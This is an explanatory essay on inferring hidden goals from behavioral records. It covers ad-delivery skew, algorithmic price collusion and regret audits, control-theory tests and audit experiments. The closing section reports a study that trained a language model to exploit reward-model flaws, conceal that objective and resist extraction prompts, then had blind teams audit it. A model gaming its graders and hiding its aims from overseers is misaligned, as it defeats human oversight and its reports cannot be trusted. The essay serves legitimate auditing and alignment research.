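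Armen Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution and Economic Theory* (1950) makes a related argument about companies, and random behavior is one of its major themes (Heslop, 2014). Suppose 1,000 new stores each pick a markup at random between 0 and 100 percent and never change it. If only markups between 20 and 30 percent cover the rent, about 100 stores survive. An economist who visited a few years later could predict the survivors' prices quite well by assuming that they maximize profit. A log of every store from the beginning would contain about 900 failures and no changes in markup.

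Alchian's stores show emergent optimization because bankruptcy steadily pushes the surviving markups toward profitable levels. But that pressure comes from outside the stores, and none of them chooses its markup to make a profit. The overall pattern is a side effect of budgets in Becker's example and of other people's moves in Schelling's, much as geography produced a Republican lead in Chen and Rodden's simulated Florida maps.

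Shoppers and companies may still have aims. Models of random shoppers and models of deliberate shoppers predict nearly the same totals, so the totals are poor evidence for either. Finding out what individuals want requires records of individuals, including the ones who failed or moved away.

### A job ad that reached more men

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, found an unintended pattern in a deployed system. They ran a Facebook ad for careers in science and technology in 191 countries and asked the platform to show it to both men and women. Men saw it about 2.5 million times and women about 2 million times, a difference of 28 percent. Among people aged 35 to 44, the difference was 45 percent.

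Women's views led to a click 0.167 percent of the time, compared with 0.131 percent for men's, so the algorithm seems not to have learned that women weren't interested. Women also used Facebook at least as actively as men did. The gap didn't vary significantly with women's education, employment or equality in each country, as it might have if the algorithm had picked up local prejudice.

Lambrecht and Tucker traced the gender gap to ad prices. Facebook auctions each chance to show an ad, and other advertisers bid more to reach women, particularly younger women, who are valuable customers for many retailers. The careers site initially offered at most 20 cents a click in every country, for both men and women, so it lost more of the auctions for women. The gap was a side effect of the ad system optimizing for cheap clicks.

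The advertiser's bills would not have shown this difference in price. The advertiser paid an average of 12 cents a click for both men and women, because it paid only when its bid won. To find the difference, the researchers had to collect the bids that Facebook recommended for reaching each group. Lambrecht and Tucker doubt that regulators would have learned much from reading the algorithm's code either, since they would probably have found only an attempt to keep advertisers' costs down.

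### The same audience, different ads

In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) tested the price explanation and found a second cause. They first ran one ad for the same audience on daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up more than 55 percent of the people reached on very low budgets and less than 45 percent on high ones, as expected if women cost more to reach.

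Ali and colleagues then kept the budget the same and varied the ad. A bodybuilding ad reached an audience more than 75 percent male, and a cosmetics ad reached one more than 90 percent female, although neither ad specified a gender. The picture had the largest effect. When they swapped the two pictures after six and a half hours, the audiences' gender balance reversed within an hour, with no significant change in how often men and women clicked.

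To find out whether Facebook's software was classifying the pictures, the researchers made some of them 98 percent transparent, so that people saw only a white square. Among all US users, these pictures reached an audience about 60 percent male when they showed things that stereotypically interest men, and about 45 percent male when they showed things that stereotypically interest women. People couldn't have been reacting to the pictures, so the software must have been using the image data to choose the audience.

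Real job ads showed the same kind of skew. In the most extreme cases, the audience reached was 90 percent male and 72 percent white for lumber jobs, 85 percent female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75 percent Black for jobs at taxi companies. All the job ads ran at the same time, targeted the same audience and had the same budget. They faced the same competition from other advertisers, so the price of reaching different groups could not alone explain the differences.

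These gaps were probably side effects of predicting who would click, like the repayment lender's gap, which comes from predicting who will repay. However, the job-ad figures would look the same if someone had told the system to show lumber jobs to white men. Ali and colleagues could separate the effect of price from the effect of content because they chose the budgets and the pictures. Their results fit a general prediction of interest better than a special instruction about lumber jobs, mainly because similar gaps appeared in ads for bodybuilding, cosmetics and music.

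### When balance becomes a target

Facebook's ad system has changed since those experiments. In 2022, its parent company, Meta, settled a US Justice Department case by agreeing to balance the audiences of housing ads. It later voluntarily extended this balancing to job and credit ads. Audience makeup is now a target that Meta specified, so tests of the system show how a known target looks to outside observers.

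Among the people eligible to see an ad, Meta compares each group's share of that ad's views with its share of all ad views. It adds up the differences, ignoring their signs, and divides by two. If men get 40 percent of the ad's views and women get 60 percent, but each group gets 50 percent of all ad views, the result is 10 percent. The system then raises or lowers the advertiser's bids to reduce this difference. Under the settlement, the figure for race must be no more than 10 percent for at least 81 percent of housing ads with 1,000 or more views.

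Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, ran 36 pairs of identical ads for products such as golf, hair care and insurance. They labeled one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which switched the balancing system on. In the 18 tests for race, the imbalance was always above 10 percent without the system and always below 10 percent with it, falling below 5 percent in 15 cases. For example, a hair-product ad reached an audience that was 60 to 65 percent Black without balancing. With the housing label, its audience was 43 or 44 percent Black in all three repetitions.

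When the researchers labeled the same ad as a job or credit ad instead, its audience was 55 to 60 percent Black. The voluntary version of the system therefore seems much weaker than the one the settlement requires, at least for this ad.

The researchers couldn't see the shares Meta was aiming for, so they estimated them from the average audience of the balanced ads. Their test shows that quite different ads ended up with similar audiences, but it can't confirm that Meta chose the right shares. The similarity matters to an auditor looking for a hidden target because golf and hair products would normally attract different people, so something was canceling the difference.

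Balancing also reduced the number of people the ads reached by 9.8 percent on average and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12 percent. A system that gives up reach to keep its audience's makeup steady is more likely to have that makeup as a target than one that gives up nothing. The size of these changes is less informative, because Imana and colleagues found another way to balance audiences that reached more people for less money.

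An auditor who measures the wrong quantity could still miss the target. The settlement counts views, so an ad that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times is perfectly balanced. An auditor who counted people would find an extreme skew. Missing demographic data also make auditing harder. Meta has to estimate users' race from their surnames and zip codes, and *Into the Unknown* (2026) examines how to correct skewed ad delivery when such data are missing.

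### High prices that nobody agreed on

Companies that agree to keep prices high break US antitrust law, but courts generally want evidence of an agreement, and pricing algorithms may keep prices high without one. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and three other economists simulated markets in which each seller's algorithm was programmed only to maximize its own profit. The algorithms still reached prices above the competitive level without communicating.

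Calvano and colleagues used Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of how much each price will earn in the long run. The algorithm usually charges the price with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another at random. Their versions also stored recent prices, so they could respond to what a rival had charged.

High prices in such a market have at least two possible explanations. The algorithms may have learned to punish price cuts, making them unprofitable, or they may have failed to discover that a cut would be profitable. To find out, Calvano and his colleagues forced one algorithm to lower its price and then let both continue. The rival lowered its price too, and afterward both prices gradually rose again.

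*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) describes a market that shows why that reaction matters. With the paper's numbers scaled up to dollars, one seller has a cost of $10 and the other $20, and each visitor values each product at a random amount between $0 and $100. If both sellers compete, they charge about $50 and $55. If they charge $60 and $65 instead, the lower-cost seller earns $16.94 per visitor. If it then cuts its price to $50 while the rival stays at $65, it earns $17.55, a gain of 61 cents. If the rival responds by dropping to $55, the lower-cost seller earns only $15.95, which is 99 cents less than before the cut, so one period of punishment is enough to wipe out the gain from one period of undercutting.

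When a pricing algorithm punishes a rival for cutting its price, that is emergent optimization, because the algorithms have learned to push prices back up without being told to. If the algorithm had ignored the cut, the high prices would look more like a side effect of poor learning.

Researchers disagree about how often algorithms learn to punish. Hartline and his co-authors cite a 2022 paper by den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, who examined Calvano's algorithms in detail and found too little evidence that these algorithms systematically learn to collude. Abada and Lambin showed in 2023 that prices can look collusive because the algorithms setting them explored too little.

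Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, simulated the same two sellers with algorithms that had no memory of past prices and so could not punish anyone. In most of the 100 runs, each a million rounds long, the prices still settled at $60 and $65 because the algorithms' profit estimates were inaccurate. An auditor who saw only those prices could not tell whether the threat of punishment was keeping them high.

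The same uncertainty affects real markets. Hartline, Long and Zhang cite research by Assad and colleagues on German gas stations, which found that prices rose substantially in two-company markets after both companies switched to pricing algorithms. The price rise is evidence that the algorithms affected competition, but it doesn't show how.

### Measuring the profit a seller gave up

Outside auditors usually can't force a seller to cut its price, so Hartline, Long and Zhang propose a test that uses records to measure regret, which is the extra profit a seller could have earned by charging other prices while everyone else behaved as they did. A seller that competes for every sale should have little regret in the long run, but its regret keeps growing if it holds its price up when a cut would raise its profit.

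The table shows what the cheaper seller in the example would earn at four prices if its rival charged $65. The last column shows what it would earn if its cost were $30 instead of $10.

| Price | Visitors who buy | Profit per visitor, cost $10 | Profit per visitor, cost $30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 43.9% | $17.55 | $8.78 |
| $55 | 38.9% | $17.49 | $9.72 |
| $60 | 33.9% | $16.94 | $10.16 |
| $65 | 28.9% | $15.88 | $10.11 |

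A seller whose true cost is $10 has a regret of 61 cents per visitor if it charges $60, because it would have earned that much more by charging $50.

A normal sales log wouldn't contain the other rows of this table. The proposal estimates them from the algorithm's random experiments. For each round, the seller records the price it charged, how much it sold, and the probability it had given to each price. Suppose it gave $50 a 5 percent probability in each of 10,000 rounds. It would have charged $50 about 500 times and made about 219 sales at that price. The auditor counts each of those sales 20 times, because the seller tried $50 in only about one round in 20. She estimates that charging $50 in every round would have produced 4,380 sales in 10,000 rounds, or 43.8 percent, which is close to the true figure. Because the seller picked the $50 rounds at random, she can treat them as typical of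 the whole period.

The full test uses calibrated regret. For each price *p* that the seller charged, the auditor looks for the replacement *q* that would have earned the most, and she adds up the gains:

*R*(*c*) = Σ_*p* max_*q* (1/*T*) Σ_*t* π_*t*(*p*)[(*q* − *c*)*x*_*t*(*q*) − (*p* − *c*)*x*_*t*(*p*)].

Here *T* is the number of rounds, *c* is the seller's cost, π_*t*(*p*) is the probability of charging *p* in round *t*, and *x*_*t*(*p*) is the share of visitors who would buy at that price.

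Replacing each price separately matters when a seller has private information. Suppose the cheaper seller can recognize visitors who value both products at $50 or less. It charges them $30 and charges everyone else $66, the same as its rival. No single price would have earned it more, so a comparison with the best single price would show no regret. But the seller would have earned more by charging $60 every time it charged $66, and calibrated regret includes that loss.

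### What the regret test misses

The auditor rarely knows a seller's cost, so the test uses the cost within a plausible range that gives the lowest estimated regret. This can hide regret, as the table shows. If the seller's cost were $30, then $60 would be its most profitable price and it would have no regret. In the simulations with memoryless algorithms, the estimated regret was about $1.20 per visitor at the true cost of $10, including losses from the algorithm's random experiments, but only about 30 cents at an assumed cost of $30. With a limit of 60 cents, an auditor who knew the true cost would fail the seller, but one who allowed for costs up to $30 would pass it. The 2025 paper suggests investigating what costs are reasonable in the market and requiring pricing software to log the cost each seller enters.

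Failing the test isn't proof of collusion either, because a seller that prices badly for any other reason will also have high regret. The refined test assumes that each price a seller never tried would have sold as well as the next lower price it did try, or that everyone would have bought if there was no lower one. An honest store that always charged $50 would therefore fail, because the auditor would have to assume that every visitor would have paid $45. Hartline and colleagues think it is reasonable to make sellers supply the evidence, since good pricing algorithms are available and can add a few random prices at little cost.

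The test also needs a great deal of data to give the auditor a firm guarantee. Suppose a seller chooses among 19 prices up to $95 and gives each at least a 1 percent chance in every round. The formula in the 2025 paper implies that distinguishing a regret of 60 cents from one of $1.20 with 95 percent confidence could take up to 1.8 trillion rounds. This is the worst case, and the simulations gave useful estimates after a million rounds, but the method is still better suited to sellers with many sales, such as busy websites, than to small shops.

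Even with unlimited data, an auditor would learn only how the seller's algorithm behaved in one run. An algorithm could secretly flip a coin on its first day to decide whether to collude or compete permanently. If it competes, its records look like any competitor's, and the auditor cannot learn that it might have colluded. Hartline and colleagues prove that no test of such records can reliably estimate the regret of the algorithm as a whole, so they test what the seller actually did.

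A forced price cut can show whether an algorithm punishes its rivals, while a regret test checks whether a seller's prices make sense for a company that wants profit now. The regret test can flag both Calvano's punishing algorithms and the memoryless ones that reached high prices by accident. That may be enough for a regulator who wants lower prices, but someone who wants to know whether the algorithms learned to collude still needs to know how they react to a price cut.

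### Prices that move together

New laws in California and New York, along with federal proposals, are meant to suppress even implicit exchanges of information between pricing algorithms, according to Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*. Prices that carry information about rivals' prices look like a sign of coordination.

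The 2026 paper proves that independent learning can produce such prices too. It considers an algorithm that keeps its calibrated regret low and faces an opponent that learns gradually, so that it drops a slightly worse option slowly. For any such pair, there are games in which play never comes close to an equilibrium where neither player has useful information about the other. If the two reach an equilibrium in such a game, at least one of them must therefore have useful information about the other, even though they exchange no messages and each responds only to its own profits. The proof uses specially constructed games, so it doesn't show that every market works this way, but it does show that a regulator can't treat all such information as evidence of a plan.

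High prices may also appear sooner than early simulations suggested. Hartline and colleagues cite 2026 experiments by Luo and colleagues in which several kinds of algorithm, including large language models, reached prices above the competitive level much faster when they started with pretrained strategies. An auditor might then have only a short record from before prices rose.

### Which features of a record helped

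The size of a pattern was a poor guide to whether anyone had aimed for it. Traders acting at random came close to perfect efficiency, and an ad that specified no gender reached an audience more than 90 percent female. Repetition across platforms was also weak evidence of an aim. Lambrecht and Tucker found that their careers ad favored men on three other platforms too, which reflected a shared market for attention rather than coordination between the platforms.

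Records that followed individuals were more useful, because random shoppers make inconsistent choices and Alchian's stores never change their markups. Seeing how a quantity behaved when other things changed also helped. Under Meta's balancing system, the racial makeup of the audience stayed nearly the same from one ad to the next, while under the older system it changed with the ad's picture. Calvano's algorithms raised their prices again after the researchers forced one of them to cut its price.

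Giving up profit was also informative, although it didn't identify the target. The steering lender refused 180 qualified applicants from group B. If each loan would have earned $500, the lender gave up $90,000, which is hard to explain if profit was its only target. An auditor could estimate that loss from a log only if the lender had approved some similar applicants at random, as pricing algorithms try random prices. Even with an exact figure, she couldn't tell why the lender gave up the money, because a target for group B, a legal limit on new loans or a full database at one branch could each have caused the same loss.

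## Whether watching can replace intervening

An auditor who could change a lender's circumstances might find out within weeks why it turns away good business. If she can only read the log, she has to hope that the circumstances changed on their own. People who infer goals from behavior disagree about how much she loses by relying on such changes instead of making them herself.

### Pushing on the suspected target

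The standard experiment comes from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. The experimenter disturbs a quantity that the system may be controlling and watches whether the system counteracts the change. *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (Powers, 1978) calls this the test for the controlled quantity. The forced price cut in Calvano's simulated markets worked similarly.

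Suppose credit bureaus begin including on-time rent payments in credit scores, and the share of group B's applicants who score at least 660 rises from 42 to 50 percent. A lender with a fixed cutoff of 660 now approves 50 percent of them. A second lender had also used 660, but only because that kept B's approval rate at 42 percent. It raises its cutoff for B to, say, 675 and still approves 42 percent. Before the scores rose, the two lenders' logs could have been identical.

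A push in the other direction would help show whether the lender treats 42 percent as a target or a maximum. If only 35 percent of B's applicants scored above 660, a lender that wanted a rate of exactly 42 percent would lower its cutoff, while one that only wanted to keep the rate from going above 42 percent would let the rate fall.

Powers tried the test on people. He gave each participant a handle that moved a bar of light up and down a screen, while a computer moved the same bar by a slowly changing random amount. Participants could detect the random push only through its effect on the bar. When asked to hold the bar still, practiced participants typically kept it within about 2 percent of the screen's range.

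In a harder version, the screen showed four bars, each with its own random push. The handle moved all four, and the participant chose one to hold steady. To identify that bar, Powers compared how much each bar moved with how much it would have moved if the handle and the random pushes had been unrelated. The chosen bar moved far less than this expected amount. Over ten minutes the other three moved about as much as expected, though in short runs they could move less or more.

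Powers then covered the chosen bar with a strip of cardboard, and the participant lost control of it. Covering the other bars made no difference. An auditor could do something similar by removing the applicant's group from each application, along with anything that reveals it, such as a neighborhood. A lender that was steering by group could no longer do so, but a branch database that fills up after 420 approvals would keep blocking people as before.

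The test works only on quantities the tester thinks to measure. Some of Powers's participants kept two bars level with each other while both moved up and down, so anyone who tested each bar separately might have found no target. A lender could likewise hold B's approval rate at 70 percent of A's and let both rates rise and fall.

### Friedman's thermostat

A system that controls something well leaves a misleading log. The usual example is Friedman's thermostat, named after the economist Milton Friedman. In the example below, each gallon of oil warms the room by 10 degrees, and a thermostat controls how much oil the house burns.

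| Outside temperature | Oil burned | Room temperature | Room temperature if the furnace burned 4 gallons every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48°F | 2 gallons | 68.1°F | 88°F |
| 38°F | 3 gallons | 67.9°F | 78°F |
| 28°F | 4 gallons | 68.0°F | 68°F |
| 18°F | 5 gallons | 67.9°F | 58°F |
| 8°F | 6 gallons | 68.1°F | 48°F |

The amount of oil burned has zero correlation with the room temperature and a correlation of −1 with the outdoor temperature. An analyst relying only on these figures would conclude that burning oil does not heat the room. The American Prospect quotes a version in which a driver keeps a steady speed over hills, and a passenger sees the gas pedal move while the speed hardly changes.

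Powers measured the same effect. The handle's position usually had a correlation below 0.1 with the position of the controlled bar, but above 0.99 with the random push, which participants couldn't see. Many auditors would start by searching a log for the quantities that correlate most strongly with the system's decisions. If the system controls its target well, auditors who do this will discard the target and keep the disturbances.

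The oil burned is also uncorrelated with the number of books in the house, so a low correlation isn't evidence of control by itself. The auditor has to look for something that stayed still when it should have moved. If the oil and the weather had varied as much as they did but independently of each other, the room temperature would typically have strayed about 20 degrees from its average, but it strayed by about 0.1. This calculation uses only the record and the fact that a gallon adds 10 degrees. For a lender, the auditor can apply last year's cutoff to this year's applicants and compare the resulting approval rate with the real one.

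Good control also hides how the controller works. In the table, the furnace burns an extra gallon for every 10-degree drop outside. That figure depends on the house and its furnace, and it would be the same with any thermostat that held the room at 68 degrees. Powers uses the term "behavioral illusion" for the mistake of reading such a figure as a fact about the controller. Similarly, how much a lender raises its cutoff when scores improve depends on how the applicants' scores are spread. To keep the rate at 42 percent, an employee with a spreadsheet would have to raise the cutoff by the same amount as a trained model would.

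### Changing what actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose an experiment that changes how the system's actions affect the world, instead of pushing on the quantity. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy in response. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops water very well, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues argue that Orseau, McGill and Legg's method for comparing agents and devices could wrongly classify the rock as an agent, because it uses only what a system actually does.

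The main example is another mouse, standing on ice between two squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse ends up where it meant to go 75 percent of the time and slides the other way the rest of the time. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If the experimenter reverses the odds so that the cheese is usually on the left, going right works only 30 percent of the time, and a mouse that wants cheese should switch. With the original odds, it should also switch if the ice gets so slippery that it usually slides the wrong way. A mouse that goes right out of habit will keep going right in both cases.

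The mouse has to know about the change. If the experimenter moves the cheese once without warning, even a hungry mouse will go to the old place. Kenton and colleagues therefore mean changes that last for many trials, with behavior measured after the mouse has had time to learn.

The method can also separate ends from means, which the goal-directedness scores couldn't do. Suppose the experimenter hands out cheese at random, wherever the mouse stands. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. An auditor could test a bank that appears to want repayment the same way. If the government covered every loss from default, the bank would keep looking for careful borrowers if it valued repayment for its own sake, but not if it wanted only profit.

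By this definition an ordinary thermostat is not an agent, although it passes the disturbance test. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But if the designers had known about the rewiring, they would probably have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat and the process that created it together form an agent. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, but the policy generally doesn't adapt once it is frozen.

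If employers began to deduct loan payments from wages, nearly every borrower would repay. The repayment lender, frozen after training, would still refuse the people it refused before, but a new version trained on loans made since the change would approve many of them. Someone who watched several rounds of retraining would therefore find a system that pursues repayment, even though tests of the frozen model alone would show a fixed rule.

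An auditor who knows when the lender installed each version can use those dates to narrow down the source of the adaptation. If the policy adapts between updates, the deployed system is adapting it. If the policy adapts only when a new version arrives, she should look to the training process or the staff.

She can locate the target this way, but she can't tell whether anyone specified it. Employees who reset a cutoff to keep B's approvals at 42 percent are pursuing a designed target. A training process that learns from the lender's past decisions might reproduce the same rate without anyone intending it. In both cases, the policy changes abruptly on the days the lender updates it.

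The timing of a reaction may help show whether people or a training process produced it. Employees can react to a new law as soon as the legislature passes it, while a training process that learns only from loan records can't react until the law has affected some loans. An early reaction would therefore point to people, but a late one would prove little, because people can also react slowly.

The formal method requires an experimenter who can change any one relationship while holding the others fixed, and agents that respond optimally. The result also depends on which quantities she includes. If she leaves out profit, repayment may look like the bank's final goal. The method can also count two agents that share a goal as one. Kenton and colleagues assume experimental data throughout, and leave the question of when agents can be found by observation alone to later work.

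### What responses to many changes reveal

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that an agent's responses to enough changes in its environment reveal what it has learned about how the world works. They do this by finding the point at which the agent switches from one decision to another.

Suppose a lender makes $1,000 on a loan that a borrower repays and loses $4,000 on one that defaults. It should approve anyone whose chance of repaying is above 80 percent. It expects 95 percent of the workers at a certain factory to repay if the factory stays open. The auditor tells the lender that the factory may close, and raises the stated probability until the lender stops approving these workers. It stops at 25 percent. At that point their overall chance of repaying must be 80 percent, so

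0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25*x* = 0.80,

and *x* is 0.35. The lender acts as if 35 percent of the workers would repay after a closure.

The theorem extends this to a whole network of causes. If the agent responds optimally to every change of a certain broad kind, an observer can almost always reconstruct the causes and effects that are relevant to its goal. If the agent is only close to optimal, the reconstruction is approximate, and the error shrinks as the agent improves. The proof covers decisions that don't alter the relevant parts of the world, such as predictions.

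The observer must also already know the goal. If a default cost the lender $9,000, it would need a 90 percent chance of repayment, and stopping at the same point would imply that 75 percent of the workers would repay after a closure. An auditor who knows neither the lender's losses nor its beliefs can't use this experiment to tell these two lenders apart. Cao and colleagues' result on identifying a reward from two sets of conditions makes the opposite assumption, that the auditor knows how actions affect the world and has to solve for the reward.

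Richens and Everitt contrast their theorem with an earlier one, which implies that observation alone, even with unlimited data, is almost never enough to answer every question about the effects of interventions. This is the strongest general argument against relying on records, but it applies to an observer who makes no assumptions about what causes what. An auditor usually knows some of the causal relationships. She can be confident, for example, that loan decisions don't change last year's credit scores.

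### Reconstructing game-playing programs

*RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) tested how much experiments help in practice by asking language models to reconstruct 75 hidden programs from their behavior. Other language models had written the programs to compete in five games, including poker and a battle between snakes on a grid.

Each attempt lasted five rounds. In every round, the learner saw the hidden program play 20 opponents, then wrote a program meant to act the same way. In the experimental condition, the learner could also design up to five opponents per round and watch the hidden program play them. It could put the hidden program in a particular situation only by designing an opponent whose play would lead there, much as an auditor can send a lender applications but can't set the lender's internal state.

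The researchers scored each reconstruction by how much its actions differed from the hidden program's in the same situations, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. In poker, betting 90 chips when the hidden program bet 100 counted as a smaller error than folding. The twelve models closed between 34 and 72 percent of the distance between a simple starting program and the hidden one. For four of the models, the researchers also measured the error without experiments.

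| Model | Average error, watching only | Average error, with experiments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.22 | 0.23 |

Experiments helped in 16 of the 20 combinations of model and game, but usually not by much. Only DeepSeek's improvement looks substantial. In three of the five games, a model's results varied about as much between repeated runs as between different hidden programs, so a change of 0.01 could easily be noise.

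The quality of the experiments mattered. GPT-5 designed a snake that avoided walls and squares that were already occupied, so that games would last longer and the hidden program would face more kinds of situations. GPT-5.4-mini often submitted opponents that did nothing, and its average error in the snake game was higher with experiments (0.32) than without them (0.21).

These results are encouraging for people who have only records, but the records were unusually rich. They showed each hidden program facing 20 opponents in every round, with new games each time. A lender's log would be comparable if the lender's applicants, competitors and economic conditions kept changing. The hidden programs also stayed fixed and did not react to being tested.

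Success in this benchmark means predicting what a program does. As Rahmani and colleagues acknowledge, different programs can behave almost identically, so an accurate copy may not work the way the original does.

### Paired applications

An auditor who wants to know whether a system responds to one characteristic can run a much simpler experiment. She randomly varies that characteristic across the applications she sends in and compares the answers.

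Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, did this by sending 83,643 fictitious applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large companies. For each company, they aimed to find 125 jobs in different counties and send each job four pairs of applications. One applicant in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. They also randomized work histories and other details, and left a day or two between pairs so that employers would be less likely to notice.

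Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1 percent of the applicants with white names and 23.0 percent of those with Black names. The researchers had assigned the names at random, which avoided the problem of missing variables found in studies of mortgage records. A hidden difference in qualifications could have produced the gap only by chance, which is very unlikely with this many applications.

Judging whether a single company discriminated was harder. With 500 applications from each group and a contact rate of 24 percent, chance alone typically produces a gap of about 2.7 percentage points, which is more than the average gap in the study. Comparing applications to the same job reduces that noise but doesn't remove it. Kline and his co-authors identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that should be wrong about no more than 5 percent of the companies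 it picks. Those 23 accounted for nearly 40 percent of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

The average can also hide opposite effects. Employers as a whole contacted men and women about equally often, but some companies favored men and others favored women.

The experiment shows that names affected employers' decisions, but not why. Kline and colleagues say they measure unequal treatment "however motivated" and that their analysis doesn't reveal the practices behind it. A company might have a fixed habit of marking down certain names, or it might be trying to limit how many Black workers it hires. A disturbance, such as a large increase in well-qualified Black applicants, could distinguish the two. A company with the fixed habit would contact more of them, while a company with a limit would become stricter with them.

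Paired applications can also miss a target. The cutoff lender and the repayment lender would each give the same answer to two applicants who differ only in group. The steering lender would too, until it had approved 420 people from B. An auditor who sent all her pairs before then would find nothing wrong.

### Accidental experiments in logs

Defenders of records can reply that many logs already contain unplanned experiments. Computers fail, companies change their rules, and different people start to apply. Researchers call such events natural experiments when they change one thing for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Powers proposed the statistical version of his test for settings like this, where many uncontrolled disturbances act on a system at once.

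One possible example is Earnest's removal of the college default rate from its scorecard in 2017. If the college variable had widened a racial gap as a side effect, removing it should have narrowed the gap. If someone had been using the variable to keep the gap open, the gap might have closed briefly and then returned as another variable replaced the college one.

An outage can serve the same purpose as Powers's cardboard strip, and an auditor can learn almost as much from an accidental outage as from one she caused. Suppose a lender normally approves 70 percent of the well-qualified applicants from group B. For three days, a fault keeps its software from receiving any information about applicants' groups or neighborhoods, and it approves 57 of 60 such applicants. If the missing information had made no difference, the chance of 57 or more approvals would be about one in 650,000.

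She can do so only if nothing else relevant changed at the same time. Suppose B's scores improve as in the earlier example, but a recession begins in the same month and the lender becomes more cautious with everyone.

| Situation | Group A approved | Group B approved |
|---|---|---|
| Before B's scores improve | 60% | 42% |
| After, with a fixed cutoff | 60% | 50% |
| After, if the lender holds B's rate at 42 percent | 60% | 42% |
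| After, if the recession leads the lender to raise everyone's cutoff | 52% | 42% |

Group B's rate stays at 42 percent in the last two rows. Group A's rate distinguishes them here, but only because the recession affected both groups in the same way. If it had hurt only the industries where most of B's applicants work, a lender that cared only about repayment might have become stricter with B alone.

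The reason for the event also matters. If the lender removed the college variable because it had started to advertise at different colleges, its applicants changed along with its rule. If employees removed the variable to close the gap, they may have made other changes for the same purpose. Removal by a random hardware fault is better evidence than removal by the people whose aims are in question.

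The rival explanations must also predict different decisions after the event. A rise in B's scores would distinguish a lender with a fixed cutoff from one that holds B's approval rate at 42 percent, because only the first would approve a larger share of B's applicants. Doubling the number of applicants with the same mix of scores would not distinguish them, because both would approve 42 percent of the larger group. The doubling would, however, identify a lender that stops after approving 420 people.

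The system must have had a chance to respond to the event. A frozen model can't adapt to a change in how borrowers repay until somebody retrains it, so six months without a reaction may mean only that the next update was in the seventh month. The log must therefore include the date of every update and manual adjustment. It also has to continue through the event, so an outage that stops the software from recording its decisions is of no use to the auditor.

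Finally, she should choose the events before she looks at the results. If she examines 20 unrelated events and treats any result with less than a 5 percent probability as a sign of steering, she has a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm. She should also write down in advance what each explanation predicts for each event, which is the closest she can come to designing an experiment.

Even a careful auditor can only study the cases that occur. If B's scores stay the same for ten years, she may not be able to tell from the decisions whether the lender uses a fixed cutoff or holds the rate at 42 percent. If she could send in a few hundred well-qualified applicants from B, she might find out in a month.

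## Whether outputs suffice when a hidden goal is known to exist

Nobody can check an auditor's conclusions about a real lender unless the company shares its internal records. Researchers who study language models can avoid this problem by planting a goal in a model, training the model not to reveal it, and asking people who don't know the goal to find it. Most of these experiments let the auditor choose what to ask the model, which gives the auditor an advantage over someone who can only read a log.

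### A model trained to please its graders

In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran one of these experiments, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, the goal of doing whatever gets high scores from reward models, the automated graders used in tuning, even when users wouldn't want it.

The researchers invented 52 flaws that reward models might have. For example, reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes that included chocolate, even where it didn't belong, and lower scores to answers that advised seeing a doctor. They then trained the model on artificial articles, memos and paper abstracts that presented these flaws as real, many of them citing a fictional Oxford study. Finally, they rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the flaws and left out the other five.

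At first the model sometimes admitted its goal when asked, so the researchers trained it not to reveal it. One of the 47 flaws was that reward models give very low scores to any admission that errors in training might affect a model's behavior. The training also included prompts designed to extract the goal, so that the model would learn to resist them.

A model that had merely learned 47 separate habits would have behaved the same way on the 47 flaws it was rewarded for exploiting. To rule this out, Marks and colleagues first checked the five flaws they had never rewarded. The model exploited these much more often after the reward training than before.

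They also tested flaws the model had never encountered. They showed it several news articles, one of which reported that reward models give higher scores to answers with code blocks, and asked about a different article, on solar panels. The model put its answer in an unnecessary code block. It followed such reports more often when they concerned reward models than when they concerned other judges, such as mathematicians, so it wasn't just copying any preference it read about. Before the reward training, this difference was close to zero.

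The solar panel test required only inputs and outputs, so an auditor with black-box access could have run it. But she would have needed to suspect already that the model was optimizing for high scores from reward models.

### Four teams look for the goal

Marks and colleagues then asked four teams that did not know about the training to investigate the model. Each team had to explain why the model ended poems with a stanza about the poem itself, and to list other behaviors with the same cause. The poem habit was one of the five flaws the researchers had left out of the reward training. To succeed, a team had to trace the habit to the model's beliefs about reward models and identify more than 90 percent of the flaws.

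| Team | Access | What led it to the goal | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model's internals and training data | Internal features | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model's internals and training data | Internal features and forced openings | 31 |
| 3 | Training data, and the model through queries | Forced openings and keyword searches | 10 |
| 4 | Queries only | Did not find it | More than 70 |

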